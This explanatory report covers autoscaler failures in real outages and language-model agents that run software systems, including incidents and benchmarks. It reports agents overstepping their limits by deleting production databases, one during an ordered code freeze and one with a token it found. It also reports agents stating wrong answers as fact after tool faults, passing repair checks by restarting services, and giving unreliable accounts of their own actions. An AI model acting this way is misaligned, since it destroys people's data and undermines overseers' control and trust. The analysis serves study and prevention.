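Meanwhile, rising thread use soon triggered the opposite action, and between 7:01 and 7:15 the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers. A separate provisioning service had to configure and test each of them over the same failing network. It hit limits on open files and on requests to AWS, and eventually stopped provisioning. The half-configured servers couldn't handle traffic, but they counted towards the maximum size of the fleet, so the autoscaler reached that limit with too few working servers.

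At the same time, another program was marking servers as unhealthy and replacing them if they could not reach their backends, although the fault lay in the network and any replacement would use the same network. The load balancers, which distribute requests among the servers, handled this better. When many servers fail their health checks, the load balancers enter a "panic mode" and send requests to all of them, healthy or not. This helped Slack recover, along with retries and limits on calls to failing services. Engineers raised the file limit at 8:13, most users could work again by 9:15, and errors returned to normal at 10:40, after AWS had added network capacity.

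It is hard to tell how much harm the removals did, because Slack describes the downscaling as moderate without giving a number, and the root-cause report doesn't mention it. The network fault and the stuck provisioning service would probably have caused a long outage anyway. The order of events differs from the worked example, where thread use rises first. Slack's two signals may have had different thresholds or averaging periods. If so, using the higher of two numbers, as Kubernetes does, might not have prevented the first removals.

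### More servers, more trouble

Adding servers can also be the wrong response to slow replies, as it was in an outage on 9 September 2026 at Buildkite, a company that runs software builds and tests for its customers. Buildkite (2026) traced the outage to Redis, a shared data store in which each node accepts at most 65,000 connections. At 18:43:10 UTC, connections to one node began to time out. Programs that tried to reconnect overwhelmed the node, and requests slowed down. Twenty seconds later the autoscaler began adding pods, and each new pod opened its own connections to Redis. Several nodes soon reached their limit, which slowed requests further and led the autoscaler to add still more pods.

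By 18:50 Buildkite was running about five times as many pods as at the start, and it stopped adding them only because it had reached the maximum. Errors had ended by 19:10, but a routine software release at 20:02 added pods and restarted the loop. At the worst point, 24.7% of requests to one interface failed. Buildkite has since raised the threshold for adding pods and lengthened the time the autoscaler waits before acting, which slows the loop. Its plan to cap the pods' total demand for connections would do more, because it would prevent the loop from exhausting Redis.

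A delay between an action and its effect can cause a similar runaway. If an autoscaler adds 5 pods every 15 seconds and each takes three minutes to start, it will have ordered 60 before the first one can affect the metric. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026) analyses one such outage, using Buildkite's write-up. A software release had filled all the spare room on Buildkite's machines, so new pods had to wait for new machines. The metric that had triggered the scaling didn't improve while they waited, so the autoscaler requested more pods. When the machines arrived, the rush of new pods overwhelmed the internal directory that Buildkite's services use to find one another. Buildkite had set a high maximum number of pods to avoid running short, so the usual limit on a runaway was missing.

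Health checks can mislead in the same way as processor use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, during which AWS put new servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on working equipment alternately failed and passed, so AWS's software kept removing capacity and returning it. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered a larger automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 am Pacific time, engineers disabled the failover, and the healthy equipment came back into use.

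AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks. The reasoning is the same as for Slack's panic mode. If each of 20 servers independently had a 1% chance of being broken, the chance that ten were broken at once would be about 2 in a million billion. When ten fail their checks together, a shared cause is far more likely, and it may well be a fault in the check or the network. The cause could also be a bad software release that really has broken every server, but then there are no good servers to switch to.

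Wrongly removing a server during a fault can do much more harm than wrongly keeping one, because the operator may be unable to replace it. Buildkite's *Post-incident review for 20th October 2025* explains that the company paused software releases when it heard of the AWS outage, to prevent its systems from scaling in. Its service stayed stable for several hours. Traffic then grew, AWS could not supply new servers, and by 17:00 UTC Buildkite was using all the capacity it had. The worst-affected customers waited over an hour for their jobs to start.

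### What learning changes

A learned autoscaler might recognise a stall by combining signals. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six learning algorithms the processor use, memory use, request rate, latency, error rate and number of pods of a simulated service. The fixed rule used for comparison, a version of the Kubernetes formula with a 70% target, used only processor use. Processor use is low in both a stall and a quiet period, but in a stall latency is high and requests keep arriving. A policy trained on both could learn to tell them apart.

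If the training data contain no stalls, a policy may learn to associate low processor use with low demand, just as a policy trained only with working traffic detectors treats every zero reading as an empty lane. With a hand-written rule, an operator can see which signal the rule uses and add a second signal. A neural network spreads the association over many weights, so the operator would have to find it by testing and remove it by retraining.

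Training on stalls may not be enough, because the reward can favour removal even when every measurement is right. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Zhang and colleagues' reward at each step was

$$r_t = -(0.01\,n_t + v_t)$$

where n_t is the number of pods and v_t is 1 if the service misses its latency or error target and 0 if it meets it. Normally a miss costs as much as 100 pods, so extra capacity is well worth buying. But if a backend is completely dead, v_t is 1 whatever the controller does. The number of pods is then the only thing it can change, and the best immediate reward comes from running a single pod. A controller that looks far enough ahead would also count the misses after the backend recovers, when one pod is too few. That incentive weakens if the outage lasts longer than the controller looks ahead.

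Zhang and colleagues did not test faults, so this remains a prediction from the formula. Even without a fault, one of their algorithms settled on a single pod in all five of its training runs and badly missed its targets. They attribute this to a mismatch between the algorithm's continuous outputs and the whole numbers of pods it had to choose.

In ordinary operation, the fixed rule was the cheapest of the controllers that kept misses reasonably low on all six traffic patterns. On bursty traffic, an autoscaler trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) averaged 13.7 misses, 54% fewer than the rule's 30.0, but cost 24% more. Some of that reduction may come from the five extra signals rather than from learning, since Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed rule that also used latency. Their miss counts also need some caution, because they define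 a miss as a step in which the service breaks its target but report up to 989 misses in runs of 240 steps.

*Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (Asadi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested two PPO autoscalers on real and synthetic workloads and found unstable policies and degraded performance. It attributes these problems to changes in traffic and in the system since training, late and unreliable metrics, and interference from other automation, which hides the effects of the autoscaler's own actions. Slack's outage included that kind of interference, as one program removed servers for low processor use while another replaced servers that failed health checks. An autoscaler that learned from those records could attribute the effects of both programs to its own action, much as the controller in the Indiana house attributed the warmth from a shorter period of heating to a full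 hour.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that autoscaling is a partially observable problem. The stalled server supports this conclusion, since a processor reading of 30% could come from either a quiet service or a stuck one. Two autoscalers are a small sample, though, for their wider claim that these problems explain why hardly anyone uses learned autoscalers in production.

### Nine predictions, seven of them wrong

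Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested that explanation on three influential learned systems. DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs. Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another. Rossi, which they named after the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced it, is an autoscaler. They wrote down in advance their predictions that each system would do worse than a hand-written one under each of three conditions: delayed observations, a workload with more very large jobs, and small hostile changes to its input.

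They simulated each case 30 times for both controllers under matching conditions. They used the measure from each system's original paper, which was average job slowdown for DeepRM, total cost for Rossi and average completion time for Decima. Lower is better on all three. The table shows the hand-written controller's result minus the learned one's, so a positive number means the learned system did better. The delay was 10 seconds for DeepRM and Rossi.

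| System | Delay | More very large jobs | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

The data contradicted seven of the nine predictions. The other two are weak evidence about the effect of disturbances, because Rossi was already 85.8 units behind without any. The test also measured which controller was ahead, not whose performance had dropped more, so DeepRM's result under hostile input counts as a failed prediction even though its lead shrank from 24.5 without disturbance to 23.6.

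The learned autoscaler's largest advantage depends almost entirely on which controller it is compared with. When given old readings, the threshold controller supplied with Rossi's simulator swung between the minimum and maximum number of pods and repeatedly left the service loaded to about three times its capacity. Khilji and colleagues replaced it with a controller built to the Kubernetes specification, which ignores deviations of up to 10% and waits five minutes before removing pods. The learned autoscaler's advantage under delay then fell from 965 units to 23. In the other three conditions, including the one with no disturbance, the Kubernetes-style controller did better by 32 to 52 units.

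They then tried eight settings of that controller. The learned autoscaler never led by more than 62 units under delay, and it lost even under delay when the target was 60% or higher.

The lead of 965 is therefore no evidence of robustness, since it mostly reflects the collapse of a weak opponent. The lead of 23 does not show that the learned autoscaler is fragile, either. Its cost was still lower in all 30 runs with delay. Without delay it had trailed the Kubernetes-style controller by 31.6 units, so the delay raised its opponent's cost by about 55 units more than its own. An operator would need to know how much the learned controller's own performance falls when it runs as it would in deployment, and the evidence on that is unstable. Rossi keeps learning while it operates. When Khilji and colleagues froze its policy, it lost to the threshold controller by 233.7 units under the same delay.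 But the frozen version was poor to begin with, at a cost of 608.9 against 204.1 for the learning one, so that is not a fair test of delay either.

The cost figure also barely reflects how often each controller changes the configuration, which would matter in practice. It gives 90% of the weight to meeting the service's targets, 9% to resources and only 1% to configuration changes. Without any disturbance, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes per run and the threshold controller made 56. Buildkite's outages show how much damage rapid changes can do to the services around an autoscaler. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting these quantities separately and treating service targets as constraints instead of terms in a weighted sum.

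DeepRM's lead under delay comes partly from the test's design. When a delayed decision was no longer possible, the test made the hand-written controller do nothing, which happened in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. Substituting a more sensible action cut the lead by 63%. Decima has the best claim to robustness because it stayed ahead under delay even against a stronger hand-written scheduler. But the simpler scheduler beat it in 24 of 30 runs when the delay setting was a quarter of the original. Decima's developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned hand-written rules on a real cluster. Their released code cannot reproduce that comparison, and Khilji and colleagues measured only a 3.0% gain over the simpler scheduler in its simulator.

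The hostile inputs altered DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states and Rossi's in 21% of steps, but had little effect on the totals. Saad Saoud found the same pattern in the simulated building, where slow-moving air explained it. Khilji and colleagues suspected that DeepRM often had several almost equally good actions, so a wrong choice did little harm. But when they retrained it with 3 visible options instead of 10, it did not become more vulnerable, and the cause is still unknown.

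None of this tests an unresponsive service, because the simulators do not include component failures. A stall can mislead a controller for much longer than a delayed reading can. With a 10-second delay, a rise in load reaches the controller 10 seconds late, which is usually soon enough if the controller waits before removing servers. In a stall, the reading is current and correct, but it stays low for as long as the backend is stuck. A five-minute wait is more than enough for a 10-second delay, but Slack's network trouble lasted more than four and a half hours.

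## Language-model agents that operate software systems

Engineers now use language-model agents as well as autoscalers to operate their systems. An autoscaler's worst mistake is choosing the wrong number of servers, but an agent can do almost anything that a person with the same access could. The agent's language model reads a task, writes a command, reads the output as text, and repeats this until it determines that the task is finished. The commands may search logs, query a database, or restart or delete a service.

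Working with text gives an agent an advantage over a numerical controller in recognizing faults. A traffic-signal controller gets the same 0 from an empty lane and a dead detector, but an agent may read "permission denied" or "connection timed out", and it can run another command to find out more. The agent loses that advantage when a fault produces normal-looking output, and the harm then depends on what the agent can do next.

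### How a fault turns into a fact

When an agent queries a database's customer table and gets zero rows, the table may be empty, the agent may have connected to a test database, or its account may lack permission to see the rows. Some databases leave out restricted rows without returning an error. If the agent concludes that the table is empty and rebuilds it, the rebuild may delete the customer records.

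| What the agent receives | What it may conclude | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A list with no entries | Nothing exists | It searched the wrong account or region |
| No error message | The command worked | The command failed and the software discarded the error |
| "Access denied" | The login is broken and needs fixing | The account is barred from that system on purpose |
| A complete record | This is how things stand now | The record is an old copy |

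*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, lists similar faults, including tools that report success without changing anything and tools that return outdated data. For one fault, it cites a bug report about software that dropped error messages from an agent's history. The agent could not see that its call had failed, so it repeated the call indefinitely.

### Three cases

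In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which records Gupta's report, a command to create a folder failed and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It then moved files there one by one, overwriting all but one. On many systems, moving a file into a folder that doesn't exist renames the file. If three files were moved in turn to a missing folder called "new", each would be renamed "new" and replace the one before. Listing the folder after trying to create it would have revealed the failure, and a move command that refuses to overwrite would have prevented the loss.

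In the second case, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* explains that Terraform keeps a state file that maps the description to the real resources. Without that file, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet built. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop that lacked the file, so Terraform started to duplicate systems that were already running.

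The agent then began removing the duplicates. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that it unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one without his noticing. It proposed using Terraform for the removal because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let it run the command that destroys everything listed in the state file. The older file evidently listed the real system, because the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers. Fortune (2026) reports that the database held years of course data.

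Terraform can list what it is about to delete, and anyone who read that list would probably have spotted the production database. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. Real systems had looked absent because of the missing file, and the outdated file then made them look safe to delete.

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Login details did not match in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent apparently concluded that deleting a storage volume would fix the fault, and it deleted the volume using an access token it had found. The volume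 held both the live data and the recent backups, and a single request to the hosting company, Railway, erased them all.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists the missing safeguards. Railway's interface required no confirmation, the backups were stored on the same volume as the data, and the token worked outside staging. Crane blamed these gaps more than the model. Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

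### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane's post says that the agent "confessed in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. This caution applies most to the agent's inference, which is the least certain part of the case.

The explanation of an earlier incident depends even more on the agent's own account. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had panicked in response to empty queries. This would fit the pattern of an agent treating an empty result as a fact, but the only evidence in the published reports that the queries led to the deletion is the agent's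 reply.

Other parts of the story are better supported. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". The missing safeguard was therefore a barrier between development and production. Replit had backups and recovered the data.

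When asked why it did something, a model writes new text that fits the conversation so far. If the conversation contains empty queries followed by a deletion, panic is a plausible explanation for the deletion whether or not the queries influenced it. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested such explanations on four models by giving them 30 routine office requests and replacing the tools' results with empty or incomplete ones marked as successful. Nothing in the requests was sensitive, yet agents explained some of the failures as safety refusals.

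A log of commands, outputs and times is much better evidence of what happened. To find the cause, an investigator could rerun the agent many times from the same point, with the query returning the correct rows in half of the runs. If the deletions stop in those runs, the empty result helped cause them.

### Misreading, persistence and permissions

An agent has misread a fault if accurate information would have changed what it did. The Gemini CLI case probably qualifies, since the agent would have had no reason to move files into the folder if it had been clearly told that the folder didn't exist.

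A different failure occurs when an agent understands an obstacle and works around it, which better error messages would not prevent. OpenAI tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and counting how often they acted on targets they did not have permission to touch. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the later GPT-6 Astra in none. PocketOS may be an example of this failure, because the agent could have correctly read the login mismatch as a barrier and then used another token to get past it.

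Permissions determine how much damage either failure can do. In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their costs went down in one region after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes employees who said such tools had the same permissions as a human operator and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same outage with any tool or by hand. Neither account describes a fault that Kiro misread, so the outage is evidence only about permissions.

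One incident can involve all of these problems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* examined 310 records of agents investigating simulated outages. Even Gemini-3-Flash, which the study describes as failing cleanly, averaged 2.6 kinds of failure per record.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

Incidents show that misreading a fault can do serious harm, but they don't show how often agents do it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured this by deliberately breaking tools and comparing the agents' answers with the correct ones. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and each faulty run contained one of nine faults. Over 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The last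 rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B, but the type of fault mattered more than the model.

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Access refused by the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
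| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a file, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% figure for incomplete data probably understates the danger, because the fault did not change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

Kaynar and colleagues also kept the fault in the same position and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with incomplete data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Empty results were much less misleading than incomplete ones, but with 324 runs of each kind, the gap between empty results and refusals could easily be chance. These tasks ended in an answer, so the experiment did not measure how often an agent would delete something after an empty result.

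The researchers' explanation is that agents accept faulty data at first sight. The evidence for this is good for incomplete and garbled data, since agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of those runs. The researchers also report that agents gave false answers in only 7.0% of runs with three or more retries, compared with 20.7% of runs with one or none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only retries after a visible failure. Incomplete data, the most misleading fault, never looks like a failure, so it falls into the low-retry group almost by definition. When access was refused, the rate of false answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent tried again.

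Warnings helped mainly with faults that were already visible. An instruction never to invent values lowered the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but for incomplete data the rate went from 38% to 40%. A second model that monitored the agent, together with code that checked its figures against the tools' output, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for incomplete data fell only to 32.1%. The monitor acted only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. The $32,000 would also pass a check against the tools' output, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

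*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar divide in 1,920 trials with six models, on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Asking one pair of models to check every result barely changed how often they detected wrong values (59.6%, compared with 60.6% without the request).

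The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared models that reason at length with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. But Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. The reasoning models also changed their next action 10.4 points more often, so some may have noticed the fault and adapted without saying so.

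Kraishan's results on recovery are less reassuring than they look because they don't cover what the agent told the user, which is where a misread number is most likely to end up. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials left the simulated system in the same state as a run without faults, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without faults.

Sometimes the records fit more than one cause, and a model cannot tell which is right however carefully it reads them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) builds pairs of records that look identical to the model but come from different injected faults, so a model that names a single cause for such a record is guessing.

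### Diagnosing and repairing live services

Other benchmarks test agents on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two of the first to use live systems, usually inject one fault into an otherwise healthy service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reuses 34 problems from these two benchmarks and adds 56 more, including disk errors and overloads that persist after their trigger is gone. It also adds noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent both found the cause and repaired the service, first without noise and then with it. Stratus was built for site reliability engineering, and the other two are general coding agents.

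| Agent and model | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% / 45.1% | 17.9% / 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% / 52.0% | 28.2% / 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% / 51.0% | 15.4% / 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% / 27.5% | 10.3% / 12.8% |

Oddly, Claude Code did better with noise on the new failures, but the difference is only 19 successes against 11, from 13 problems with three runs each, and may not mean much. Over all 90 problems, noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that agents seized on the first plausible anomaly and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes the same habit in another agent, which often left some files unread. When disk reads failed intermittently,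 the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk.

An agent can also repair a service without understanding the fault. After a wrong diagnosis, repairs still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, partly because agents kept trying while the symptoms lasted. Older benchmarks sometimes accepted less than a repair. Clark and colleagues note that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could pass by restarting programs until the alert cleared, with the defect still in place. Restarting improved only the alert, which was a proxy for the service's health.

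Newer models score higher on diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis on saved snapshots of outages, and every model scored below 50% when the benchmark launched in May. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. These scores do not measure the harm a wrong repair might do, because an agent cannot make a snapshot worse.

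*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running services. The benchmark injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and called the agent every two minutes. For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to its alerts, another third for then finding the cause, and the rest for repairing it before the benchmark removed it. The best system, which grouped alerts by fixed rules and called a language model once per round, scored 41.3 out of 100. A runbook, a set of hand-written rules with no language model, came second with 33.5, while Codex and Claude Code scored between 8.1 and 20.4. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

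Tian and colleagues also compared the slow and failed requests in each run with those in a run where nobody intervened. Five of the nine agents left users worse off when they ran on Kimi K2.5, by as much as 50%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. The runbook also left users worse off, by 11%, so the problem is not limited to language models. Each figure is an average of only three runs, one per application.

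The schedule was deliberately harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and there was no human team for comparison. In the main test with Kimi K2.5, one of the agents did not complete all three stages, from alerts to cause to repair, for any fault. When it faced only five faults, it completed all three for 16.7% of them, though those runs also differed in other ways, including how often the agent could act. Under the full load, its incident reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per round as faults accumulated, while its inspections of the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

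## Detecting faults and detecting divergence

To catch these failures early, an operator needs to know whether a measurement is false and whether the controller's score is diverging from the objective. A tool that detects one problem can miss the other. The simulated cooling controller that learned to run no chillers had accurate readings, so no sensor check would have stopped it. Ali and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they designed the reward for their hotel valves. A bonus for using less energy than a target would have rewarded the controller for keeping a valve shut while the room overheated. In their formula, the worst discomfort subtracts 0.4 points and energy has a weight of 0.6, so any bonus above 0.67 would have outweighed the discomfort penalty.

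A check on behaviour can miss a broken sensor. Suppose an engineer compares a learned signal controller with a trusted rule that serves the longest queue. If the northern detector is dead, both receive readings of 0 for the north and 3 for the east, so both choose the east. Because they agree, the comparison doesn't reveal the fault, even as the northern queue grows.

### Checks on one sensor at a time

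The simplest fault checks need only one sensor's own readings and a few limits.

| Check | Raises an alarm when | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The value is physically impossible | A dead traffic detector's 0, which could be an empty lane |
| Jump | The value changes faster than the real system can | A slow drift |
| Stuck value | The value has not changed for too long | A constant bias on a reading that still varies |
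| Staleness | The reading's timestamp is too old | An old value that the software has stamped with the current time |

Saad Saoud tried the first two in the simulated building. The controller rejected carbon dioxide readings outside 380 to 5,000 parts per million and any that differed by more than 800 from the previous valid reading. The share of wrong decisions barely changed, from 2.59% to 2.60% with ordinary errors and from 5.27% to 5.29% with heavy drift and missing data. This is weak evidence about the value of such checks, because there was almost nothing for them to reject. The simulation already clipped every reading to the same range, and its ordinary drift was about 6 parts per million a day.

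A stuck-value check needs a limit on how long a reading may stay the same. Suppose a working thermometer reports every five minutes and repeats its previous reading half the time, at random. An alarm set to go off after 12 repeats in a row, which take one hour, would give a false alarm about once every 28 days. With a two-hour limit, it would give one about every 320 years. In practice, false alarms could be more frequent because the temperature of an empty room can hold steady all night. A traffic detector on a quiet road may correctly read zero for hours, so its limit has to depend on the time of day.

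### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Drift and bias usually show up only against some other source of information. A second sensor in the same place would provide it, but duplicate hardware costs money and takes up space. Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues (2018), in *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units*, proposed virtual sensors, which estimate one reading from others through the physical relations inside the unit. For example, where outdoor air mixes with air returning from the rooms, the temperature of the mixture should be

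$$T_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,T_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\,T_{\text{return}}$$

where α is the share of outdoor air. With 25% outdoor air at 0 °C and return air at 22 °C, the mixture should be at 16.5 °C. The difference between the actual reading y_t and the prediction ŷ_t is the residual:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat y_t$$

If the mixed-air sensor reads 18.5 °C, the residual is 2 °C. Any of the three temperature sensors could be wrong, or the damper that sets α could be stuck.

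No prediction is exact, so the operator has to choose how large a residual should trigger an alarm. Suppose a working temperature sensor's residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, and the software averages the 12 residuals from each hour, so the hourly average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√12, or about 0.144 °C. Now suppose the sensor starts to read 0.5 °C too high.

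| Alarm threshold for the hourly average | False alarms from a sound sensor | Average time to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 °C (2 standard deviations) | One every 22 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 0.43 °C (3) | One every 15 days | 1.5 hours |
| 0.58 °C (4) | One every 1.8 years | 3.4 hours |
| 0.72 °C (5) | One every 200 years | 16 hours |

At one false alarm per sensor every 15 days, a building with 200 such sensors would have 13 a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces that to about one every three days across the building, but delays the alarm by another two hours. That delay may not matter much in a room that warms slowly, but it would at a busy junction.

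Averaging can also delay detection. If the sensor suddenly read 5 °C too high, a test on single readings would catch it within five minutes, while a test on hourly averages might take most of an hour. An operator can run both tests, with a high threshold for single readings and a lower one for averages. The table also understates how often false alarms occur, because a real model's errors tend to persist. A prediction that is too low at noon on a sunny day will probably still be too low at one o'clock, and averaging does little to cancel errors like that.

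### How feedback hides a biased sensor

A controller can erase the evidence of a fault by acting on it. Suppose a cooling system aims to supply air at 13 °C and its thermometer starts to read 2 °C too high. The reading rises to 15 °C, so the controller opens the chilled-water valve until the reading is back at 13 °C. In general, if the reading is the true temperature T plus a bias b, and the controller drives the reading to its target T*, then

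$$T + b = T^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = T^* - b$$

The thermometer now reads normal, but the air is 2 °C too cold. Someone watching only that thermometer would see a brief disturbance and then normal readings, unless the bias was large enough to drive the valve to its limit. The fault now shows in other parts of the plant, such as a valve that is open further than expected for the weather.

*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) measured this effect in simulated data for an air handling unit, the machine that mixes, cools and distributes a building's air. Even with a bias of 4 °C, the supply-air thermometer's readings stayed within their usual range. But their correlation with the mixed-air temperature changed from −0.33 without a fault to −0.74 when the sensor read 2 °C high and +0.86 when it read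 2 °C low.

The mixing formula did not help here. Chahine and Noura scored it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty day gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one. Its AUC was between 0.33 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. The formula does not include the supply-air sensor, which sits downstream of the mixing point, so a physical model can be correct but irrelevant to the sensor that failed.

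Their own detector predicts each of eight temperatures from the unit's other measurements, using a model trained on fault-free data. It then scales the size of the residual:

$$z_t = \frac{|y_t - \hat y_t| - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of |y − ŷ| on fault-free days. The detector flags a day if the daily average of z exceeds 3 for any sensor. It detected the 4 °C biases on at least 98% of days and the −2 °C bias on every day, but the +2 °C bias on only 83.3% of days. It raised no false alarms.

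Feedback probably explains the misses, which are surprising given the size of the bias. Based on the errors that Chahine and Noura report for the supply-air model, a z of 3 corresponds to an average residual of about 0.27 °C, and the bias was more than seven times as large. Supply air is nearly always close to its target in fault-free data, so a model can predict it well by staying near the target. The controller also brings the biased reading to the target, which would keep the residual small.

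The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chahine and Noura counted false alarms on the same fault-free days they had used to calculate μ and σ. Those days also came from the last fifth of the simulated year. In summer, the correlation between supply air and mixed air drops to nearly zero with or without a bias, so the detector might do worse then, although it can use other sensors.

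Detecting a fault is also easier than locating it. With the 4 °C biases, the biased sensor had the highest typical score. With the 2 °C biases, the mixed-air sensor scored highest and the biased sensor second, so a technician who replaced the highest-scoring sensor would have removed a working one. Mechanical faults were easier to distinguish from sensor biases, because a stuck valve or damper does not move to the position the controller commands. With a biased sensor, commands and positions matched almost exactly.

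A learned controller adds a difficulty that these tests did not cover. The virtual sensors learned how temperatures relate under one control system. If a retrained controller runs the plant in new ways, that change may make the predictions fail and trigger the alarm even when every sensor works. An engineer could retrain the virtual sensors on the new data, but they would then learn any bias already in that data as normal.

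### Comparing a controller with a trusted one

To detect divergence when the true reward is unavailable, one can check whether the controller behaves unlike a controller that people already trust. Pan and colleagues built the first benchmark for this from their traffic and epidemic simulations. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. Every few steps, their detectors take the state that the unknown policy has reached and compare the probabilities that each policy gives to the possible actions. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

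$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the policies agree exactly. Other detectors used the Hellinger distance for the same purpose. The score for a whole run was either the average distance or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

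One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward and left out the ambiguous cases. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
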